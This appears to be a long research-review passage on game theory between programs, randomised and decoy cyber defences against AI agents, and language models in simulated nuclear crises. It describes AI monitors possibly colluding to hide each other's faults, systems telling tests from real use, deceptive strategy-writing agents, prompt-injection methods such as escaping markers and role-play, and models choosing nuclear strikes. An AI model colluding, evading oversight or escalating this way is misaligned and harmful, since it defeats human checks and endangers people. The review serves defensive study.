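Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its rival will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

When FairBot meets a copy of itself, the search looks circular. Each program will cooperate only if it can first prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and academics, and around 95% guessed that both programs would defect. In fact, both cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that would come true if someone proved them. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

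1. Take the sentence "If the programs verify this sentence, they will both cooperate."
2. Suppose the programs verify it. They can also confirm that they have done so, and can therefore conclude that both will cooperate.
3. Each program cooperates once it has proof that the other will. Verifying the sentence would therefore lead to cooperation, so the sentence is true.
4. The first three steps are themselves a proof of the sentence. The programs can find this proof, so they cooperate.

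The two programs don't need to have the same text or even use the same programming language. The search for a proof could be very slow, since the simplest method tries every possible string of characters in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues note that programs that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second, but they left building a practical version as an open problem.

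### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could instead run its rival's code and copy what it does. But two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by adding a small chance of cooperating outright. With a chance of 5%, for example, the program works like this:

1. With probability 5%, cooperate without looking at the rival.
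2. Otherwise, simulate the rival's program playing against this one, and copy its action.

When two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 5% chance of ending it, so the chain is 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the action of the program it simulated, so both players cooperate.

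If a company always defects against this program, the program cooperates 5% of the time. The company's average payoff is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10, well below the 2 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, defecting would earn more only if the chance of outright cooperation were above 50%.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that this program is easy to write and works even when the rival's code is hard to interpret. But the program doesn't extend easily to three players. Each program would then simulate each of the other two with probability 95%, starting 1.9 new simulations on average, so the simulations would tend to multiply instead of dying out.

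### How being readable can hurt

A program that always cooperates is safest when nobody can read it. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit such programs. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its rival would defect against a program that always defects. A rival whose code shows that it cooperates with everyone fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it and collects 3 points.

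Programs that cooperate by default can also end up defecting when they can read each other's code. Critch and colleagues compare two programs that search for proofs up to a length limit. DUPOC, a version of FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that its rival will cooperate. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its rival will defect, so it never defects against a rival that cooperates. If the limit is high enough, two DUPOCs cooperate with each other, but two CUPODs defect. The argument from Löb's theorem works equally well for defection, so each CUPOD finds a proof that the other will defect, and defects because of it. With a limit too low to find that proof, they would have cooperated.

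Critch and colleagues apply this to companies and other institutions. Two institutions may be at peace only because neither understands the other well enough to predict an attack. Opening their records may then start the conflict they feared. The researchers advise institutions to adopt DUPOC's rule before becoming transparent.

When DUPOC plays CUPOD, the friendlier program, CUPOD, cooperates and DUPOC defects, so with the payoffs above DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. Critch and colleagues suspected this but couldn't prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved it for a particular proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a program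 that defects, so it must be the one that defects.

DUPOC also defects against a cooperative rival whose code is too complicated to analyse. This gives developers a reason to write clear code, but it penalises those who can't.

Readable code also makes threats more credible, because everyone can see that the program will carry them out. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In the table above, that is 1 point. Suppose the second company publishes a program that, if both companies submit it, always cooperates for the first company and defects 40% of the time for the second. If the first company submits anything else, the second company's program always defects. If the first company accepts, it averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, while the second averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4.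 If it refuses, it gets at most 1, so it does better to accept the unfair deal.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a program that always defects ignores what it reads. Duclaux and colleagues worked out how eight programs would play against one another and found three groups of equilibria. In the first, both players always cooperate, and in the second, both always defect. The third is a single equilibrium in which both cooperate about 61% of the time.

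To see which of these outcomes a population might reach, the researchers simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. The results for two pairs of programs depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs, and if the answer is the opposite of what they assumed, the share of populations reaching full cooperation falls to 95.9%. This is encouraging, but real rivals would choose their own programs rather than use the eight the researchers chose.

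### How much transparency is enough

Rivals usually know something about each other without seeing all the code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program only a signal about which of the eight programs it was facing. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of the program's uncertainty that the signal removed. They also varied how confident a program had to be that it was facing a suitable partner before it cooperated.

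When programs required 80% confidence and signals were based on their behaviour, cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. At a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. A transparency of 0.14 was enough for programs that required only 50% confidence, but programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The sharp threshold exists under only one answer to the same unsolved question about proofs. Under the other answer, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but it does not begin at a single point.

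If real systems behaved this way, disclosing a little could be the worst choice. A company would give rivals information they could use in an attack without revealing enough to make cooperation possible.

Duclaux and colleagues also treat cooperation as a danger. If developers use one AI system to check another, the two might cooperate by hiding each other's faults. Limiting what the systems can see of each other makes this collusion harder, as it would for members of a price-fixing cartel. So whether a firebreak is useful depends partly on whether people want the systems on either side of it to cooperate.

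### Language models that read and write strategies

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can use visible code. They first gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated.

The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names. Scrambling every name in the code lowered this only to 84.2%, which suggests that the model was following the program's logic and not just recognising a famous strategy. Strategies that used chance were harder to predict. Newer models may do better, but the task was easier than judging a real rival because it involved a single, very simple partner.

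In a second experiment, agents based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten stages, and the researchers ran each pairing ten times. At every stage, both agents wrote a new program after seeing the code their rival had used in the previous stage. The programs could also read each other's code while they played. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it helped.

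The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones that often wrote code mainly to mislead its reader, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types. GPT-4o classified the tactics, so the counts depend on another model's judgement.

After the first stage, only 9.9% of the agents' programs showed no reaction to the rival's previous code. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler as agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the rival's last move. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt a rival by taking coins of its colour, the programs grew more complex until the last stage. Seeing each other's code therefore led to something like an arms race in the Coin Game but not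 in the prisoner's dilemma.

The two games also differed in a simulation of which agents would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score always won.

These results are weak evidence for program equilibrium itself. Each program played ten rounds against its rival, so it could punish a defection without reading any code. The programs also read each other's code much less after the first stage. The experiment suggests that language models can understand and respond to visible strategies, but it doesn't show that visibility made them cooperate.

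### The code shown must be the code that runs

Tennenholtz's result assumes that a computer runs exactly the programs that the players have read. Without that guarantee, a company could show its rival a cooperative program and run one that attacks. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both sides can always make such a switch unnoticed, and neither chooses its program at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Disclosure therefore helps only if it reveals something that a cheat can't fake.

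Short programs could meet this condition. The two Amazon booksellers' pricing rules each amounted to one multiplication, and a marketplace that ran both rules itself could have guaranteed that neither seller switched to another rule. A large neural network is much harder to check because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of instructions. A company could publish all of them without giving its rival any proof of how the network would act. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research into the internal workings of such networks will make them easier to check, and they accept that their own programs are far simpler.

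Simulating a network avoids the need to understand it, but the network must behave the same way in the simulation as in reality. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests can't deter cheating if a system can tell them apart from real use. Simulation also requires a working copy of the rival's agent, which an attacker could use to practise. A neutral operator could run the simulation and report only the result, but both sides would have to trust the operator. Rival states would find this especially hard, since they would need a way to verify which agents each had actually deployed.

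## Randomised, rotating and decoy defences

A defender that can't verify a rival's code can still reduce the value of what the rival learns by choosing its defences at random, replacing them regularly or planting decoys. It doesn't need anyone's consent to do this.

### One guard and two targets

Randomising helps here for the same reason as in the two-server game. Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 2 and 1 to an attacker. If the guard always stands at the first target, the attacker can take the second and gain 1 every time. If the guard stands at the first target with probability 2/3 and at the second otherwise, the attacker gains only 2/3 on average whichever target it chooses, even if it knows the odds.

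This is a Stackelberg security game because the defender commits to its odds first. The attacker has no reason to keep adapting, but it keeps attacking because each attack still gains it 2/3 on average.

The odds depend on the defender's estimate of how much the attacker values each target. If the attacker actually values both at 2, it will attack the second and gain 4/3 on average, whereas even odds would have limited its average gain to 1.

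In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR, developed at the University of Southern California, to plan vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. ARMOR solves a larger version of this game, with many targets and several types of attacker, and uses the resulting probabilities to draw each schedule at random. People who write such schedules by hand tend to fall into patterns. It is hard to tell how much ARMOR has helped, because attacks on airports are rare anyway.

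### Timing resets against hidden takeovers

*FlipIt*, a game that van Dijk, Juels, Oprea and Rivest published in 2013, is about when to defend rather than where, which was the question in the airport game. Two players compete for one resource, such as a server or a password, and either can move to seize it at any moment. Takeovers are hidden, so a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player scores for the time it is in control and loses a fixed amount for each move.

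Suppose a defender resets a server every 10 hours on average, and an attacker takes it back once every 10 hours. The table shows the share of time the attacker controls the server.

| Defender's resets | Attacker can't learn the timing | Attacker learns when the last reset happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 hours apart | 50% | Almost 100% |
| At random, 10 hours apart on average | 63% | 63% |

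Against the fixed schedule, an attacker that knows nothing about the timing arrives, on average, halfway between two resets. If it learns the time of one reset, it can predict all the others and strike just after each. If a reset is equally likely at every moment, knowing when the last one happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next. To control the server 90% of the time, the attacker would then have to retake it about every two hours.

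Resetting at random times works better than a fixed schedule against an attacker that can learn the schedule, but worse against one that can't, because random timing sometimes leaves long gaps between resets.

Whether the contest continues depends on the cost of each move. If the defender resets a server at random times, 10 hours apart on average, an attacker who takes it over keeps control for an average of 10 hours at most. If each takeover costs the attacker the value of 12 hours of control, attacking loses money and the attacker should give up. But if an AI agent cuts that cost to the value of six minutes of control, the defender has to reset the server at least every six minutes on average to deter attacks, and pay for each reset.

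### Rotating AI workloads

*ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular resets for AI services that run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many machines. ADA deletes each running copy of a service and starts a fresh one from the original files, on a schedule or when a monitor detects something unusual. The new copy has a new network address, and anything an intruder left in the old copy's memory disappears.

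The paper describes a design but reports no tests of it against attacks. It proposes measuring how long an intruder survives and how much extra effort an attack takes. It acknowledges that rotation may not prevent a quick theft and is hard to use with programs that must remember earlier work. Very frequent rotation can destroy evidence and hide an intruder that keeps coming back.

An attacker can easily break back in after a reset if the fresh copy has the same flaw. Suppose the defender resets a service every hour and an attacking agent needs five minutes to break in again. The agent then has control for 55 minutes in every 60, or 92% of the time. Resetting at random moments, an hour apart on average, would still leave it in control 92% of the time, because it notices as soon as its connection drops. Random timing helps in FlipIt only because the resets are hidden.

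By default, ADA also leaves permanent storage unchanged. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' notes survived sandbox resets because the notes were in a shared package store. A reset has to cover everything an intruder can write to, or the next intruder can continue the last one's work.

### The limits of shuffling addresses

Defenders also move their systems between network addresses to make them harder to find. The table gives an attacker's chance of finding a target that could be at any of 1,000 addresses.

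| Addresses probed | Target stays put | Target moves at random after every probe |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 95% |

An attacker can rule out each address it has tried if the target stays put. When the target moves, every probe has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, so all 500 probes miss with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

Even perfect shuffling only doubles the average search, from about 500 probes to 1,000, and honest users have to learn the new address after every move. Having ten times as many possible addresses would make the average search ten times as long, even if the target never moved. Shuffling is more useful once the attacker has found the target, because an address the attacker has saved or sold soon stops working.

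### Varying a model's instructions

Developers can randomise the text they send to a language model in a similar way. An application usually adds the user's text to the developer's instructions, puts it between markers such as braces, and tells the model to ignore any instructions between the markers. An attacker who knows the markers can type a closing brace, and the text after it may look like part of the developer's instructions.

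Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, introduced Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, a defence that picks a pair of markers at random for each request. To build the list of pairs, they started with 100, kept the 20 that best resisted attack, and had a language model produce variations until they had 84 good ones. Long markers with explicit labels such as "BEGIN" worked best.

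They then tested the defence on an agent that summarised text, running each of 1,200 attacks five times on each of four models. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time with GPT-3.5, 1.9% with GPT-4, 4.3% with DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% with Llama 3.3. The researchers had collected or generated the attacks beforehand, and no attack changed in response to a reply. They left adaptive attacks to future work.

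Their own formula shows how little the randomness can do. Suppose there are *n* pairs of markers and an attacker guesses one. A correct guess always succeeds, and an attack with a wrong guess still succeeds with probability *r*. The overall chance of success is:

1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *r*

With 100 pairs and *r* at 5%, this comes to 5.95%. An unlimited supply of markers would lower it only to 5%, because the remaining attacks don't depend on guessing the marker. For example, attacks that ask the model to play a character succeeded 33.4% of the time with Llama 3.3.

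In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) generated a new pair of markers for every request, because the old list is public and a marker that leaks once stays useful to attackers. One newer attack, which disguises its words with numbers and claims to be urgent, succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts on Llama 3.3 with the old list and in 38 with fresh markers. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash the figures were 45 and 38, too close to show a real difference.

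The improvement on Llama probably has little to do with unpredictability. The attack was a fixed text that didn't try to reuse a leaked marker, and no marker leaked in any of these runs. More likely, the new markers made a clearer boundary for that model. Fresh markers do limit the damage from a leak. When an attack told the model to repeat its markers, the model did so every time under both methods, but a leaked fresh marker was useless for the next request.

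### Averaging out the randomness

A random defence can also give an attacker more chances. A fixed defence that blocks a particular text today will probably block it tomorrow, whereas a random one may let it through on a later attempt. If an attack has a 5.95% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in 12 attempts about half the time, and in 50 attempts about 95% of the time. Randomness protects best when a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker, as at the airport, where an attacker caught at a checkpoint doesn't get another try.

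A more skilful attacker looks for an attack that works against most of the defence's random choices. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner demonstrated this in 2018 with image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. Changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier misidentify it. One defence resized each picture by a random amount and added a random border, so that changes designed for one version would fail on the next.

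To beat the randomised defence, the three researchers ran many random versions of the same picture through the classifier. For each version, they calculated which small changes would push the classifier towards a wrong answer. They then averaged the results and adjusted the picture accordingly. Repeating this many times produced pictures that fooled the classifier under almost any random draw, and its accuracy fell to zero.

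An attacker needs many trials to average out the randomness in a defence. Suppose it has two drafts of an attack, one that works on 30% of draws and one that works on 40%. After 25 trials of each, the worse draft will look at least as good as the better one roughly a quarter of the time. After 400 trials, this will almost never happen. A cap on attempts therefore makes a random defence stronger, as long as the attacker can't run the trials on its own copy of the system. Anyone can run Llama 3.3 with the published list of markers, so a cap gives Polymorphic Prompt Assembling little protection.

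Adaptive attackers have beaten most of the fixed defences that researchers have retested, and the 2018 results suggest that randomness alone would not have prevented this.

### Decoys that grow as the attacker explores

A decoy gives an attacker false information. Security staff have long planted honeypots, fake systems that no honest user has a reason to visit. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) adapts the idea to defend against AI agents, with 15 techniques for hiding real assets, planting fake credentials that expose whoever uses them, and trapping agents in loops. In tests, the techniques protected all 11 practice machines, which were of the kind used in hacking competitions.

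Fixed decoys did much worse in a later test. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested attacking agents on 15 real web applications with known flaws. The agents ran on four models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3), giving 60 pairings of model and application. Each agent had three attempts at each application, with up to 200 actions per attempt.

| Defence | Pairings in which the agent exploited the real application |
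|---|---|
| None | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed decoys together | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie, a fake server prepared in advance | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd, a fake server whose replies a language model writes | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 0 of 60 |

The agents ignored most of the fixed decoys or dropped them after one or two checks, because the decoys didn't fit what the agents were looking for or led nowhere.

AgentSnare builds its decoy as an attacking agent explores it. It advertises a way into a fake server in places that attackers usually check. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one to suit what the agent seems to be looking for. A conventional program checks the file against everything the agent has seen and saves it, so the agent finds the same contents if it looks again. To train the model, the researchers generated several possible files at each step,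 simulated how an attacker would respond to each and kept the one most likely to hold the attacker's attention.

AgentSnare left the real flaws open. About half of the agents' actions went to the decoy, but some still went to the real application. An attacker could make up for the diverted actions by taking twice as many, but the decoy also misled the agents about whether they had succeeded. Of their 724 valid claims to have completed the attack, 648 relied on evidence from the decoy. An attacker who checked whether the stolen data were real would discover the trick and could send the agent back.

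These are strong results, especially against Claude Opus 4.6, which exploited 13 of the 15 applications when they had no defence. But the same researchers built the defence and designed the test. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) also tested a decoy that adapted its responses to the attacker, and attacks on the real application fell only from 46 of 48 runs to 38. Nearly every undefended run exploited the real application's single flaw, so a decoy may help less when the real way in is easy to find.

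### Decoys as alarms

A defender who knows where the flaw is can repair it instead of setting a decoy. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared the two approaches in a small laboratory system that leaked a secret key. An attacking agent stole the protected records in all 20 sessions with the leak open and in none with it closed. Replacing the leaked key with a fake one also stopped every theft, and the system detected and blocked the agent in 19 of the 20 sessions.

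The fake key therefore added detection but no further protection. Detection is still useful, because a defender who only closes the leak doesn't learn who was trying to use it. In a separate test, an attacker who logged in to a decoy was blocked within about 0.3 seconds, while an honest client completed all 100 of its requests.

The attacking agents in these tests ran on small models, and Ghifiardi makes no claim about larger ones. The results don't contradict AgentSnare's, because AgentSnare is meant for flaws the defender hasn't found and so can't repair.

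Security staff treat any use of a decoy as strong evidence of an attack because they assume honest users have no reason to touch it. AI agents weaken that assumption. In one of Ghifiardi's runs, an agent doing legitimate work already had a valid key, but it found the decoy key, used that instead and lost its access. Such false alarms matter a great deal if the defender's response is harsher than a temporary block.

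### Do these defences end the race?

Attackers can learn to recognise decoys such as honeypots. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested the same attacking system with and without advice about honeypots. Without advice, it correctly identified 19% of them. With an explanation of the telltale signs, it identified 97% and mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. The signs appeared about equally often in both cases, so the attacker had already been encountering them but failing to interpret them. The paper also showed that an attacker can disable a honeypot it has recognised or make it report false information.

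One published list of signs could therefore spoil thousands of identical honeypots. A decoy that writes new material for each attacker should be harder to identify from such a list, and there is some evidence for this. In a test of AgentSnare against Rouxii running on GPT-5.4, Rouxii exploited none of the 15 applications. However, it exploited only three of them with no defence, so the test had little room to show a difference. Rouxii also relied on fake evidence in a smaller share of its completion claims (77.6%) than the ordinary GPT-5.4 attacker did (96.5%).

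*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a defence system whose decoys contain hidden instructions for the attacking model. One version sent the attacker into an endless series of pointless actions. Mantis succeeded more than 95% of the time against attackers running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

By 2026, models had become better at detecting and rejecting such instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a trap that works without the agent obeying hidden instructions. A fake service requires written text before it releases the credentials an attacker wants, and the defender infers from the style of the text which model wrote it. Using both the style and the names that agents gave when asked, the defender identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Agents told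 to hide their identity gave false names, but their writing still helped to identify them.

Defenders and attackers adapt to each other over months, which is the slower form of an AI–AI arms race. Most of these defences make the race more expensive without ending it. The guard game is an exception because its attacker can't invent a third target, whereas attackers of software keep finding new ways in. A race can also end if attacks become unprofitable, as in FlipIt. AgentSnare may help make them unprofitable because its language model runs on a single graphics card, so the defender pays no fee for each reply while the attacker pays for every wasted action. But the attacker's costs also fall as models become cheaper, and nobody has yet shown that decoys made criminals give up.

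### When striking back is escalation

Some decoys also attack the attacker. A second version of Mantis tricks the agent into giving the defender control of the machine the agent runs on. AgentTrap prompts the agent for its API key, the credential it uses to pay for its model. It obtained the key in nine of 48 runs, and all nine involved the same two of the eight attacking programs. Three other programs ran on Claude models that recognised the trick and refused. Another kept the key where the agent's tools couldn't reach it, so the key would have been safe even if the model had been fooled. Such counter-attacks therefore work best against careless attackers, who may not be the most dangerous.

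Escalation means making a conflict more intense or wider. Wasting an agent's time with a decoy or blocking its access stays within the defender's own systems. Taking control of the attacker's machine moves the conflict onto a computer that the defender doesn't own, so it is escalation even if the defender was attacked first. A captured API key is a borderline case. Receiving it or reporting it to the company that issued it does little harm, but using it to run up bills or read the attacker's files would be a new attack.

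Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues consider such methods unsuitable for general use because they can count as hacking back, which is generally illegal for private companies in the United States and many other countries. A counter-attack may also hit another victim, because attackers often work through other people's computers. OpenAI took a week to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If Hugging Face had struck back automatically that weekend, it might have broken into the systems of a company that didn't know it was attacking anyone.

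Two automatic counter-attackers could also start a conflict by accident. Suppose one company's research agent uses a fake credential it finds on another company's server, as Ghifiardi's legitimate agent did. The second company's defence takes over the machine the agent runs on. The first company's defence detects the intrusion and strikes back. The fault lies in how the two defences interact, as it did with the two booksellers' pricing rules.

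A defender has milder options. Ghifiardi's system cut off a suspected attacker for only 15 minutes, which limits the harm if the suspicion is wrong. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes luring an attacking agent into an isolated copy of the service, where it can do no damage. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, point out that isolating a compromised machine immediately reduces the risk but may reveal that the defender has noticed the intrusion. Letting the intruder continue in a controlled environment shows the defender what the intruder is trying to do, and does not give the intruder's owner a new attack to respond to.

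## Language models in simulated crises: measuring and limiting escalation

A defence agent that can block, mislead or strike back at an attacker needs a limit on how far it may go. During the Cold War, strategists studied the same problem for states with nuclear weapons. Researchers now use the strategists' ideas to test how language models behave in a crisis, and engineers could use the same ideas to restrain automated defences.

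### Kahn's ladder and Schelling's slope

The American strategist Herman Kahn, in *On Escalation* (1965), described conflict as a ladder with 44 rungs. Each rung is a type of action more dangerous than the one below it, and at each one leaders have to decide whether to climb further. The lowest is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously (review in The Harvard Crimson, 1965). The highest is "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has.

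Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups. A threshold matters more than an ordinary gap between rungs because both sides can recognise it without discussing it. Two governments may disagree about whether 20 air raids are worse than 15, but both can tell whether a nuclear weapon has gone off. If they want to keep a war limited, not using nuclear weapons is an obvious limit, and there may be no equally obvious one beyond it. Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to thinking and warned against using it as a rigid template for every crisis, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022).

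In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper the further down someone goes. Leaders on the slope choose how much risk of slipping to accept, not disaster itself, and each hopes that the other will turn back first. If every day of a standoff carries a 5% chance of an accidental war, the chance of war exceeds one half after 14 days, because the chance of avoiding it for that long is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49.

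If conflict is like a ladder, a party can keep it limited by refusing to climb. If it is like a slope, the party also has to spend less time near the bottom and make accidents rarer. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) raised the related objection that Kahn's ladder relies on rational choice, and leaders may not be thinking rationally once someone has used a nuclear weapon.

People can use an escalation ladder to describe a conflict by naming its stages. Researchers can also number the steps to score crises and compare them. A ladder can also be used to restrain a conflict, by fixing which steps a party may take and who has to approve them. A recent proposal for deterring dangerous AI projects relies on a ladder of sabotage for this last purpose.

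### Scoring eight simulated nations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first widely cited test of escalation by language models. The researchers simulated eight invented nations with goals and histories loosely based on real countries. In each simulation, one model played all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran ten simulations for each of five models in each of three starting situations: neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack.

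They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level *x* a score of 2^*x* − 4, which they did not show to the models. De-escalation therefore scores −2, ordinary diplomacy 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear attack 60.

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over a simulation. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some simulations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would predict these jumps. Military strength rose with every model in every situation, although the nations could have disarmed. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons in about 0.2% of their actions in the neutral situation, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety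 training used them in about 7% of its actions.

The score adds up actions, so many small steps can outweigh a catastrophic one. A nuclear attack counts for as much as 15 acts of posturing, and 30 conciliatory acts cancel it out. In the neutral situation, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 without any violent or nuclear action, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.44 even though it sometimes used nuclear weapons. Llama-2-Chat scored lower largely because it took about a third as many actions. Measuring how likely a model is to start a nuclear war requires counting nuclear attacks separately, as Rivera and colleagues also did.

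These models date from 2023 and are now several generations old, so their rates of escalation say little about current systems.

### A nuclear crisis with 30 options

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

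On each turn, both models chose simultaneously from a ladder of 30 options. Eight options made a concession, one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions, 11 used non-nuclear pressure or force, and 10 involved nuclear weapons. The models read a description of each option but saw no numbers or ranks. Each model also announced an intended action but could then take a different one. After the turn, each side saw what the other had announced and done.

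In 95% of games, at least one side reached the rung for a limited nuclear strike or a higher one. Two of the higher rungs are threats rather than attacks, so the share of games with an actual strike may be slightly lower. The table shows how far each model went in its 14 games, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat against cities or higher | Full-scale nuclear war |
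|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both by accident) |

The accidents came from a rule that added Schelling's slope to Kahn's ladder. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even a mild one, the game had a 5–15% chance of moving that choice up one to three rungs. The opponent saw the resulting action but did not know it was accidental. The rule turned two of GPT-5.2's choices, a final warning and several limited nuclear strikes, into attacks on cities.

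GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when games had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It reached the rung for a limited nuclear strike in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of games without one. In one game that was about to end, its reasoning described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but the alternative as certain defeat.

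No model chose any of the eight concessions. The closest any came was returning forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Threats and attacks rarely made an opponent retreat. After a model chose a limited nuclear strike or anything more escalatory, its opponent de-escalated 14% or 18% of the time; Payne gives both figures.

How far a crisis escalated also depended on which models played each other. In one scenario about allies' trust, Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

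Each model could study its rival's past behaviour, but this did not reliably calm the crisis. In games without a deadline, opponents predicted from GPT-5.2's past moves that it would hold back, so they pressed harder. In a game with a deadline, Gemini predicted from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint that it would not use nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes immediately afterwards. Readable code might show what a rival would do in circumstances that its past behaviour doesn't cover.

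### What the game rewarded

The rules gave the models strong reasons to escalate. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher rung gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game, regardless of how many civilians had died. A model that made a concession would have lost territory unless its opponent conceded more. Threats against cities also had their full effect on territory only after one side had crossed the threshold of nuclear use.

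This makes the missing concessions less surprising, since a person playing to win might also have refused to make any. It doesn't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 often held back under the same rules and lost.

The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming briefings. One told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. Gemini's deliberate choice of full-scale war came on the fourth turn of this scenario. Another warned that defeat would destroy the regime and that all options had to be considered. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's, but replies that each model behaved consistently across different stories. He also notes that GPT-5.2 had held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline. Running every scenario with and without a deadline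 would separate the two effects.

Another objection is that the game primed the models to imitate the Cold War. One leader was a young, Harvard-educated president, and the other was an unpredictable party boss with a huge army. Payne answers that some history is useful because it gives the models a recognisable situation. He also had the models play both sides, and they behaved very differently from each other when given the same briefings. This shows that the briefings did not dictate every choice, but the Cold War setting may still have made all three models more willing to use nuclear weapons.

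### Asking once, without an opponent

Another test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had no opponent and no contest for territory. It used 76 scenarios about nuclear escalation and 75 about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered each version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

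Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of these answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. The test differs from Payne's in that each question stood alone and no rival responded. Only GPT-5.2 was tested in both.

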